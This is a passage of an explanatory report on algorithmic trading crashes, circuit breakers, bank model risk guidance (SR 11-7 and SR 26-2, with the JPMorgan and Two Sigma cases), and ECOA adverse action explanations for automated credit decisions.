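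The 1.3% figure is less persuasive, because total volume includes all the contracts that intermediaries traded with one another. A better comparison is with other investors who were building or reducing lasting positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45, such sellers sold about 80,000 contracts net, including the mutual fund's 35,000, and the corresponding buyers bought about 50,000. Without the fund, these investors would have bought slightly more than they sold. Some of the buyers may have bought only because the price was falling, so this doesn't prove that the fund caused the crash, but its sale was clearly large enough to matter.

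Researchers also disagree about how the fund sold. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never submitted orders that would execute immediately, which would make the program less likely to have pushed the price down directly. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the fund's trades, found that half its orders were market orders, which do execute immediately. They also argue that the usual link between the prices of the E-mini and SPY may have broken down.

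### The seller and the spoofer

The official report did not name the mutual fund company. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that the press had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas, which said it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading at the time. The regulators did not accuse it of breaking any rule. Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

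In April 2015 the US authorities announced charges against Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Sarao used a program that kept large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price came close. According to the authorities, these orders were worth $170 million to $200 million on May 6, 2010, and made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders.

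Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement and the four months he had already spent in a British jail. Prosecutors had not asked for more prison time, citing his autism and his help with other cases.

Sarao admitted spoofing, but his plea doesn't settle whether he caused the crash. The CFTC argued that he had contributed to an order imbalance that was one of the conditions for the crash. His false sell orders could have discouraged buyers in a market that was already short of them. But he cancelled these orders at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used the same technique on many days without a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, who reconstructed the event from detailed market data, considered it highly unlikely that his orders caused it. The data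 used by Kirilenko and colleagues can't help settle the question because it left out orders that never traded.

So the only person convicted over his trading that day may have contributed less to the crash than a company that acted lawfully. The law against spoofing depends on what a trader intended, so it provides no way to hold anyone accountable for a crash caused by many lawful decisions.

### Pausing a stock or a whole market

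Regulators therefore made the exchanges responsible for halting trading, which they can do without first deciding who caused a crash. In June 2010 the exchanges began a trial that paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Price bands began replacing this system in 2013. Each band is set around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% above and below it for large companies and 10% for most others. Nobody can trade outside the band, so a share worth $40 can no longer trade at a penny a few minutes later. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses on every exchange.

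A second set of circuit breakers covers the whole stock market. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it is late in the afternoon. At 20%, the market closes for the day. The market-wide breakers in force in 2010 were not triggered on May 6. The current ones would have been, since the index was down more than 8% at its lowest point. They halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

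Trading pauses can also do harm. On August 24, 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, US stocks opened sharply lower and SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 stocks and funds. Most affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying the fund when it is cheap and selling the shares. That morning many of the shares had not opened or were paused, so arbitrageurs could neither value the basket reliably nor sell it. Some funds fell far below the value of what they held, which triggered more halts, and the price bands then halted some of them again as their prices recovered. The exchanges later coordinated how paused securities reopen.

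China had a worse experience in January 2016. Its new market-wide breaker paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell quickly. The breaker closed the market early on two of its first four days, and the authorities then suspended it. The US system has not had the same problem, possibly because its thresholds are further apart.

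### The consolidated audit trail

Regulators took almost five months to explain the 2010 crash. They released preliminary findings on May 18 and a full report on September 30, according to the dates on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Part of the difficulty was that no single database held all the orders, so in 2012 the SEC told the exchanges to build one. This database, the consolidated audit trail, records stock and option orders from when a broker receives them until they trade or are canceled, and links them to the customers responsible.

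Its privacy risks and cost have been in dispute ever since. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. In July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the SEC's 2023 arrangement for funding the system. The court found that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass their entire share of the costs to brokers, and had relied on an outdated economic analysis.

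The audit trail also doesn't cover futures, so it would not have recorded the mutual fund's E-mini sale or Sarao's orders. Investigators would still have to combine it with the CFTC's data to follow a crash between the futures and stock markets.

### A cascade without a common halt

Cryptocurrency exchanges have different safeguards, which mainly protect the exchange. Many customers put up collateral to trade with borrowed money. If a customer's losses use up too much of the collateral, the exchange's software automatically closes the position. This is a sensible precaution against unpaid debts, but each forced sale can lower the price and trigger another.

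On October 10, 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell steeply. Over about 24 hours, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions belonging to around 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass. No circuit breaker covered all the exchanges. Some exchanges also used a last-resort safeguard called auto-deleveraging, which closes other customers' winning positions when the losers can't pay. Traders who had bought protection against a fall could therefore lose it while prices were still falling.

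Binance, the largest exchange, had valued some collateral using prices from its own market. When USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, dropped to about 65 cents there but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere, Binance's software closed the positions of customers who had used it as collateral. Binance changed its pricing method and paid roughly $280 million in compensation, but it decided who qualified and how much they received. This is the sort of voluntary account that Bovens distinguishes from accountability, because the customers could not count on an outside body to demand an explanation or compensation.

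### Normal accidents and high reliability

Sociologists have long disagreed about whether good management can prevent disasters of this kind. Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents from the near-meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. Interaction is complex when parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can immediately understand. Parts are tightly coupled when one's output feeds straight into the next, with little time or room to intervene. Perrow thought extra safety devices might not help, because they add interactions of their own.

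High-reliability theory came from studies of organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Its supporters attribute this safety record to habits that other organizations could learn. Staff report small failures, resist easy explanations and pay attention to daily operations. They also prepare to recover from surprises and let the person with the most relevant knowledge lead, regardless of rank.

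In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) tested both theories against modern markets. Their research team held 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020, mostly at firms that specialize in algorithmic trading. They also studied Tyler Capital, a London trading firm where machine-learning software chose the trading strategies. They interviewed 18 of its roughly 50 staff, visited three times and read its incident reports.

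In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both of the undersea cables that Tyler Capital used to monitor its trading system in the US. The system was next to the exchange's computers and kept trading normally. The head of trading tried a slower monitoring tool, decided it wasn't good enough and used the kill switch, although the firm was not losing money. Staff later reviewed the incident and checked every order. Min and Borch see this as high-reliability practice, but the decision took nearly 30 minutes, a long time given that Knight Capital collapsed in 45.

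Tyler Capital also hired a law firm to stage an imaginary market disaster and then question the staff as a regulator would. To make the disaster possible, Tyler Capital had to imagine some of its own controls switched off. Few firms seem to go this far, and Tyler Capital, which agreed to be named, had an interest in looking careful. The researchers checked its claims against documents and their own observations, but a study of one willing firm can show only that these habits are possible in trading, not that they are common or prevent crashes.

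Their most important finding is that careful firms can make a crash worse. On May 6, 2010, the New York Stock Exchange's public price data ran more than 20 seconds late for some stocks, while the faster data it sold directly to traders was almost on time. Many firms' systems compared the two feeds as a safety check and stopped trading when the prices didn't match. Each firm was prudent to stop trading on data it couldn't trust, but the market lost many of its buyers at once. Stop-loss orders can do similar damage, because each firm that sells to limit its losses pushes the price closer to the next firm's limit.

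The importance of the late data is uncertain. The regulators did not think these pauses played a dominant role, while Aldrich and his colleagues considered the data problem critical. Either way, a regulator who inspected the firms one by one could have approved every safety check and missed the danger the checks posed together.

Min and Borch conclude that markets need reliable firms as well as rules for the connections between them. They cite research that found about fourteen small flash crashes on an average trading day, and the 12 minutes in October 2014 when prices of US government debt shot up and fell back with no apparent cause. These events support Perrow's view that such events are normal. But nearly all the small crashes fade without serious damage, and his theory does not explain why a few grow.

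One proposal is to make market makers keep trading when prices turn against them. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement requires derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and CME's Amsterdam exchange excuses them in extreme volatility, which is when other investors need them most. A stricter duty would conflict with the kill switch, since a firm with a faulty program has to be able to stop trading. The exchange would then need to ask firms afterward why they stopped, and penalize those whose programs had not malfunctioned.

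## Independent testing of models under SR 11-7 and its 2026 replacement

Order limits and circuit breakers stop actions that look extreme. They do little about a model that is slightly wrong in thousands of cases, because each decision looks ordinary. If a lender's software underestimates the risk of car loans, it will approve normal-looking applications for months, and the lender may not find out until borrowers stop paying. Someone has to test the model itself and have enough authority to make the lender stop using it.

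In a bank branch, this job fell partly to the loan officer. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and OCC tried to recreate it for software with their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's cover letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On April 17, 2026, all three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which is shorter and less demanding.

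### Effective challenge

SR 11-7 defined a model broadly, as a method that applies theories and assumptions to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A credit score qualifies because it estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The formula or the data may contain errors, or a bank may apply a sound model to a product it wasn't designed for.

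The main safeguard was effective challenge, meaning critical review of a model by independent experts with the standing to force changes. The 2011 text said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A bank should reward reviewers for careful criticism so that they have a reason to look for faults. Reviewers also need the technical skill to find faults, and managers have to act on what they find. As evidence of influence, the agencies suggested looking for cases in which a review had led the bank to change a model or its use.

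Complaints from a model's users are not enough because, as the agencies pointed out, users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. If a car-lending division earns bonuses for approving loans, it has little reason to object to a model that approves too many.

### One credit model from inventory to audit

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets builds a model for car loans. The steps below follow SR 11-7, but the bank and its figures are invented.

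The bank first enters the model in an inventory of all the models it uses, is developing or has recently retired. In the entry, the bank records that the model estimates a borrower's chance of defaulting within 12 months and that the bank may use it only for loans of up to 60 months. The bank also records the names of the people who built and tested the model and the date of the next review.

The head of car lending is the model owner and is accountable for the model's use and performance. A validation team outside the lending business tests the model and has the authority to restrict its use. Internal audit checks that both are doing their jobs. The board of directors has ultimate responsibility but delegates most of the work to senior management.

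The developers then document the model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand its workings, assumptions and weaknesses. If the developers leave the bank, their successors can still explain the model to an examiner.

Before the bank uses the model, the validation team assesses its conceptual soundness, including whether the developers chose sensible variables and whether the borrowers in the data resemble the bank's customers. The team also changes the inputs to see how the estimates respond. If a 1% change in income raises an applicant's estimated chance of default from 2% to 9%, the model is probably unstable. The team then tests extreme conditions, such as very high unemployment. If it finds serious problems, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight restrictions until someone fixes the problems. Here the team approves the model but notes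 that the data included few loans longer than 60 months, which is why the inventory sets that limit.

Once borrowers have had time to default, the team can compare the model's estimates with what happened. This is called outcomes analysis in SR 11-7. Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that uses a period the developers did not use to build the model. Our bank made 20,000 car loans in 2024, and by the end of 2025 it knows which borrowers defaulted within 12 months.

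The model sorts borrowers into five bands. If a band has *n* loans, each with a probability *p* of default, the expected number of defaults is *np*. If the defaults are independent of one another, the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from *np* by chance, is

√(*np*(1 − *p*))

About 95% of the time, the actual number should be within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected number.

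| Band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | 95% range | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.5% | 30 | 19–41 | 28 |
| B | 6,000 | 1% | 60 | 45–75 | 66 |
| C | 4,000 | 2% | 80 | 63–97 | 95 |
| D | 3,000 | 4% | 120 | 99–141 | 168 |
| E | 1,000 | 8% | 80 | 63–97 | 83 |
| All | 20,000 | 1.85% | 370 | 333–407 | 440 |

Band D had 48 more defaults than the model predicted. A test of whether the model ranks borrowers correctly would have missed this, because each band still defaulted more often than the one above it. SR 11-7 recommends several kinds of tests for this reason.

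The assumption that defaults are independent is unrealistic, since a recession hurts many borrowers at once. Suppose that good and bad years typically move the true default rate up or down by a tenth of the predicted rate. The 95% range for band D then widens to 88–152, and the range for all loans to 289–451. Band D still fails, but the total of 440 now falls within its range, so a manager who saw only the total could reasonably conclude that the model was fine.

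SR 11-7 left the thresholds to each bank. This bank decided before the test that a band fails if its defaults are outside the 95% range and more than 25% above the prediction. Band D's defaults are 40% above the prediction. Choosing the threshold in advance helps because a model owner who sees a bad result can usually think of a reason why the year was exceptional.

The validation team reports the failure to the model owner and senior management. Under the bank's policy, the owner has 30 days to explain it. Meanwhile, the team uses its authority to send all band D applications to human underwriters. The owner finds that dealers have started offering 84-month loans, mostly to band D borrowers. The model may still work well for the loans it was built for, but the bank has been misusing it. If each default costs $12,000, the 48 extra defaults cost $576,000, or $192 for every loan in the band.

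The owner can withdraw the longer loans or have the developers adjust the model. If they adjust it, the team should test the old and new versions against the same outcomes. If the new version does no better, it needs more work before it replaces the old one.

This back-test found the problem at least a year after it began. Ongoing monitoring should be faster. A monthly report on the length of new loans would have shown the change almost immediately, and the bank could have seen missed first payments rise within months. The bank should also track overrides, when underwriters reject the model's answer. If the underwriters' decisions consistently turn out better than the model's, the model probably needs revision.

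Finally, internal audit checks whether the validation team ran its tests on time and whether its members had the right incentives. The auditors should also ask how the software came to score 84-month loans. The 60-month limit was written only in the inventory, and a hard block in the software would have enforced it.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model, 2012

JPMorgan, the largest US bank, had an independent group that reviewed its models, but still lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits, made the trades, and they were so large that a London trader became known as "the London Whale". The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the events in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

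The bank measured the office's risk with value at risk (VaR), here an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one day in 20. In January 2012 the office's trades pushed the whole bank's VaR above its limit of $125 million for several days. Senior managers temporarily raised the limit while the office hurried to introduce a new VaR model. At the end of the month, the new model cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. The office could then keep trading within its limit, and its credit portfolio roughly tripled between the start of the year and the end of March, to $157 billion in face value.

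JPMorgan's own investigation, published in January 2013, found that the model's developer had never built a VaR model. Staff ran the model by copying figures by hand from one spreadsheet to another. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, so each change looked half as large as it should have. This probably made the portfolio look less risky than it was.

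The reviewers did little back-testing. They knew about the manual spreadsheets but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, and nobody made sure that it did. Managers in the office had also pressed them for a quick decision. So the reviewers had independence and some competence but lacked the influence to make the office wait.

In late February, another model, a risk measure that regulators had begun to require for such portfolios, estimated that the trades could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was very close to the final loss. A risk manager in the office dismissed this figure as "garbage". The estimate was expected to differ from VaR, because VaR describes losses on an ordinary bad day and this measure described losses in an extremely bad year. But under SR 11-7, a bank should investigate when a model's results differ from a benchmark.

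The office broke its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times between January and April. On April 10, the trades lost about $400 million, around six times the office's VaR under the new model. In May, JPMorgan went back to the old model and raised its published figure for the office's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

The OCC, the outside regulator, didn't do much better at first. JPMorgan had told it in January about the broken limit and the new model, which would lower VaR considerably. The Senate subcommittee criticized the OCC for failing to investigate. Regulators later penalized the bank, which agreed in September 2013 to pay about $920 million to US and UK authorities.

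JPMorgan approved the model only nine months after SR 11-7 was issued, so the case is weak evidence of how well the guidance worked once banks had adjusted to it. But it does show that a bank can have a review group, a formal approval and a list of conditions and still lack effective challenge.

### Two Sigma, 2019 to 2023

According to a January 2025 SEC order, employees at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that uses computer models to choose trades, found a problem years before it did serious damage. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

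Two Sigma approved models before using them to trade, but it stored some of the models' settings in a database that many researchers could edit. A researcher could therefore change how an approved model behaved without asking anyone. Employees had recognized this weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not address it until August 2023. By then one researcher had made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models, and the firm had made investments for its clients that it otherwise would not have made.

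Some funds did better as a result and others did worse. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money and paid $90 million in penalties, which also covered a separate violation of whistleblower protection rules.

SR 11-7 did not apply to Two Sigma, which isn't a bank, but it describes the control the firm lacked. Only approved people should be able to alter a model's code, and the bank should log every change so that auditors can check it. Validating a model before use has limited value if the model may have changed since reviewers approved it.

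The employees who spotted the weakness were competent to challenge the models, but they could not make the firm fix the problem by a particular date. The SEC could eventually impose a deadline without proving that the models were bad, because investment advisers owe their clients a legal duty and must have written compliance procedures.

### The revision of April 2026

The three agencies attributed the new guidance to 15 years of supervisory experience, comments from the industry and advances in modeling. The Federal Reserve released the text with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). In the bulletin, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models.

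| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Methods that apply theories and assumptions to produce quantitative estimates | Only "complex" methods of this kind |
| Fixed rules and simple arithmetic | No explicit exclusion | Outside the definition, unless statistical, economic or financial theory underpins the rules |
| Banks | All sizes, with less work for banks that use few models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
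| Less important models | Less rigorous treatment, but still a review at least once a year | The bank may only need to identify them and monitor their performance |
| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing |
| Validators | Generally people who did not build the model, do not use it and have no stake in the result | The rigor of the review matters more than the organization chart |
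| Top-level responsibility | The board, which delegates to senior management | No mention of the board or senior management |
| Failure to follow the guidance | No statement | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

SR 26-2's new definition of a model still covers one that estimates a loan applicant's chance of default. It probably doesn't cover a separate rule that rejects anyone whose debts exceed 45% of income, unless someone used statistics or economics to design the rule, even though the rule may determine the outcome of more applications than the model does. The definition would still cover JPMorgan's VaR model, which staff ran in spreadsheets, because it relied on statistical theory.

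A bank below the $30 billion threshold may still fall within the guidance if it relies heavily on complex models or does business that community banks traditionally don't do.

SR 26-2 bases a model's materiality on its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general. A model that wrongly refuses a few hundred applicants may be immaterial to a large bank even though the refusals matter a great deal to those applicants. Other laws protect them, but model testers now have less reason to look for this kind of harm.

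The change in what is expected of boards and senior managers may matter most for accountability. Under SR 11-7, a bank could not easily treat a model failure as purely technical, because the board was ultimately responsible and senior managers had to ensure effective challenge. SR 26-2 still recommends "well-defined accountability" and naming the individuals responsible for key tasks, but it no longer uses the term "model owner". A bank can therefore name the people who build and test a model without naming an executive who is accountable for it.

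Validators have also lost some explicit support. The 2011 text gave control staff the authority to restrict a model's use, and the new text refers more generally to "organizational standing and influence". Both versions sometimes allow a bank to use a model before validation is complete. SR 11-7 gave a shortage of data as an example, while SR 26-2 gives "an urgent business need", which JPMorgan's traders could easily have claimed.

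The statement about supervisory criticism is less of a change than it appears. SR 11-7 was guidance, not law, and in 2021 the agencies adopted rules under which examiners don't criticize a bank merely for departing from guidance. SR 26-2 repeats this principle in its introduction, with a footnote clarifying that supervisors may still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

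The car lender could therefore stop back-testing individual bands without automatically attracting criticism. An examiner could still ask why it had stopped, but would have to connect the missing test to a violation or an unsafe practice to demand a change. That may be difficult before the loans go bad.

That exception may also have become harder to use. In August 2026 the OCC adopted a rule on unsafe or unsound practices and revised its enforcement policies. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the changes focus examiners on problems that materially affect a bank's safety, soundness or compliance with the law. They also let the OCC treat a large bank more severely than a community bank for the same practice. A late review or an incomplete inventory may not seem material until a model has caused a loss.

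### Generative AI and AI agents

The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents from SR 26-2 because they considered both "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should use their existing risk management to decide what controls these systems need. The guidance still covers other AI models, such as machine-learning models for credit scoring.

If an agent handles a whole loan application, SR 26-2 covers the model that produces the credit score but not the agent. The agent may affect the result more than the model does, for example if it misreads a payslip and sends the model the wrong income.

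In April the agencies promised to ask the public for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. The law firm Orrick (2026) reported in May that the agencies still planned to do so. As of December 2, the OCC's list of *2026 bulletins* (2026) included no such request. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for assessing AI, but it creates no new requirements for banks.

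### The UK and Canada

Britain and Canada have moved in the other direction. The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 and applies to UK banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its definition of a model resembles SR 11-7's but also includes models with qualitative outputs. The PRA says banks should consider extending the same controls to complex rule-based systems that materially affect business decisions. SR 26-2 leaves these systems out. The PRA also expects a named senior manager to take overall responsibility.

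Canada's bank and insurance supervisor published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and the guideline takes effect in May 2027. It covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Like the American guidance, it lets institutions do less work on less risky models.

Neither the British nor the Canadian guidelines exclude generative AI. An international bank may therefore have to validate an AI lending assistant under those guidelines in London and Toronto, while it decides for itself what testing is appropriate in New York.

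### The dispute over the lighter regime

Banks had complained for years that examiners treated SR 11-7 as a set of fixed requirements. Meeting such requirements can take a lot of staff time. If a bank has 1,000 models and each annual review takes one employee two weeks, the reviews alone occupy about 40 people full-time. Some of that time goes to models that could never do much damage, and a slow review can delay the use of a better model.

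The OCC accepted part of this argument in 2025, when it announced that community banks did not have to validate their models every year and that examiners would not criticize a bank solely for how often it did so. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes this as a correction of earlier misinterpretations. FindKnowDo's *OCC Touts Progress on New Bank Formation* reports that Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, has also told Congress that he wants to replace "arbitrary checklists" in bank supervision with more consistent standards based on law.

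SR 11-7 also faced a legal objection. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule the Federal Reserve should have submitted to Congress. Banks could therefore argue that the rule they were following had never gone through the proper process.

The text of SR 11-7 was more flexible than these complaints suggest. It called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the review could just confirm that earlier validation was still adequate. Small banks with few models could do much less than large ones. Some of the burden therefore came from how examiners and banks applied the guidance, and the agencies could have addressed that part without removing the references to boards and senior management.

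Critics of the new approach worry mainly about AI and weaker supervision. According to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, bankers must now resolve many concerns about AI agents on their own. In September 2026 a group of state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. They want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She argued that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

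By June 2026 examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Banks also have commercial reasons to test their models, since they bear many of the losses when models fail. But JPMorgan had the same reasons in 2012, and its traders still wanted the model that gave them more room to trade.

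### Whether the guidance improved models

There is little public evidence that SR 11-7 led to more accurate models or smaller losses. It clearly encouraged banks to build model inventories and validation teams, but their existence doesn't show that either outcome improved. Examiners' findings are confidential, and a successful challenge to a model usually leaves no public trace because the bank fixes the model before it causes harm. The guidance also reached the largest banks at the same time, while the economy was recovering from the financial crisis, so simply comparing losses before and after 2011 would reveal very little about its effect.

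Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), studied German banks that used their own models to determine how much capital they needed. Supervisors had to approve these models, but the banks still systematically underreported risk, especially when they had more to gain from doing so. This supports the emphasis that SR 11-7 placed on incentives, but it does not show whether American validation teams overcame the same problem.

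The 2026 revision may make the question easier to study. Researchers could compare banks just above and just below $30 billion in assets, much as Khoei compared borrowers on either side of a credit-score threshold. The comparison would be less reliable than Khoei's because the $30 billion threshold is approximate and larger banks can also depart from the guidance. Researchers would also need the banks' back-test results, which neither version of the guidance calls for banks to publish.

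## Explaining automated credit decisions to the applicant

A bank can use back-testing to discover that its model misjudges thousands of borrowers, but this is little help to one applicant who wants to know why the bank turned them down. In a branch, they could ask the loan officer, but when software makes the decision, the lender has to work out the reasons from a calculation.

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The Act bans lending discrimination based on race, sex and several other characteristics, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. A lender that refuses a consumer must send an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. In the notice, the lender must either state its main reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them. This duty applies whether a person or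 a program made the decision.

An applicant who knows the reasons for a credit decision can correct a mistake in their records or try to become a better risk. Discrimination also becomes a little harder to hide, because the lender has to commit to an explanation.

### How a score becomes a refusal

Suppose the customer who wants $30,000 for a car applies to a lender that uses a scorecard, a simple model that awards points for facts about an applicant. This imaginary scorecard has four factors and a pass mark of 180.

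The developers set the points by studying earlier loans, and they give more points to characteristics that went with reliable repayment. By a common convention, every extra 20 points doubles the odds of repayment. If 30 borrowers repay for each one who defaults at 180 points, then at 150 points the number who repay for each default is

30 ÷ 2^(30/20) ≈ 10.6

The chance of default is therefore about 3.2% at the pass mark and 8.6% at 150 points.

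The customer has only a two-year credit history, missed one payment last year and has used 70% of their credit card limits. Their debts are fairly low for their income. They score 150, so the software refuses the loan.

### Choosing the main reasons

Regulation B requires a lender that denies credit to say which factors mattered most. Writing that the applicant failed to reach the pass mark, or that the loan was against the lender's internal policy, is not specific enough.

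The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that lenders may choose their own method of identifying the main reasons for a credit decision. Two methods are expressly acceptable. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the main reasons.

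| Factor | Customer's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 12 | 32 | 20 | 34 | 22 |
| Missed payments | 50 | 62 | 12 | 66 | 16 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 30 | 38 | 8 | 56 | 26 |
| Debts relative to income | 58 | 50 | −8 | 56 | −2 |
| Total | 150 | 182 | 32 | 212 | 62 |

This lender gives two reasons. A real scorecard usually has more factors, and a lender might list up to four reasons, since the CFPB thinks a longer list is unlikely to help. If the lender compares the customer with people who only just passed, the central part of its notice might read:

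> We cannot approve your application for a $30,000 car loan. Our main reasons are:
> - length of credit history
> - missed payment on a credit account

If the customer is compared with all applicants, the main reasons are card balances and length of credit history, and the missed payment no longer appears on the list. Applicants who only just pass also tend to have high card balances, so this customer's balances stand out only when compared with all applicants.

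The choice makes a practical difference. Paying off most of the card debt would raise that factor from 30 points to 70 and the total to 190, which is enough to pass. But the notice above lists two problems that the customer can do nothing about except wait, and it doesn't mention card balances.

The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of credit history" without adding that the history was too short. It must give the real reason, such as the age of a car (the CFPB's example), even when the connection with repayment is unclear. If a fixed rule caused the refusal, such as a ban on lending to anyone with a past bankruptcy, the lender must name the factor that triggered it. If the application passed the scoring stage and a person then refused it, the reasons must come from the person's review.

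A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender used a credit report. The applicant then receives their credit score and the main factors that lowered it, and can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. The lender must still give its own reasons, because it may refuse someone for something that has little to do with their credit score.

### When factors interact

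In a scorecard, each factor adds its points separately. Machine-learning models can also respond to combinations. Suppose the lender's new model is the same as the old scorecard, except that it takes off another 24 points when an applicant has both a short history and a recent missed payment. The customer now scores 126. The lender has to decide which of the two factors to attribute the 24-point deduction to.

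One popular answer uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation fairly. Start with an average applicant, who scores 212, and switch the four factors to the customer's values one at a time. Record how many points each switch costs. Then repeat this for every possible order of switching and take the average. For *n* factors, the points lost to factor *i* are

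Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* + *i*)]

Here *S* is a set of other factors that have already switched, *v*(*S*) is the score at that stage, and the sum covers every possible *S*.

For the original scorecard, this calculation gives exactly the shortfalls in the table, because the order of switching makes no difference. In the new model, the 24-point penalty falls on whichever of the two factors switches later. Each is later in half of the orders, so each takes 12 points of the penalty:

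| Factor | Worsen one factor at a time | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 22 | 34 |
| Missed payments | 16 | 28 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 26 | 26 |
| Debts relative to income | −2 | −2 |

The middle column shows a simpler method, which worsens one factor in the average applicant's record and leaves the rest unchanged. This never triggers the penalty, so the main reasons are card balances and credit history. With Shapley values, the main reasons for the same model, customer and average applicant are credit history and the missed payment.

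Shapley values account for the whole 86-point gap between the customer and the average applicant, but they still depend on who the lender uses for comparison. Calculating them exactly can also take a lot of computation. Four factors have 16 combinations of old and new values, while 100 factors have more than 10³⁰, so for large models software usually has to estimate the Shapley values or use the model's structure to simplify the calculation.

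It is also unclear how the CFPB's commentary applies when factors interact. The CFPB accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of its two comparisons, but an interacting factor has no points of its own to compare.

### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

Some lenders use models so complex that they can't accurately identify the reasons for refusing an applicant. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) concluded that these lenders must still give specific reasons. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB warns complex consumer credit decision models may violate ECOA* (2022) explained that a lender therefore can't defend itself by arguing that it doesn't understand its own methods. In effect, lenders shouldn't use a model to refuse applicants unless they can explain its decisions.

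A second circular, in September 2023, warned that lenders would break the law by ticking the closest item on the checklist of common reasons in the CFPB's sample notice if it did not accurately describe their real reason. The real reason could be something unusual, such as where a person shopped.

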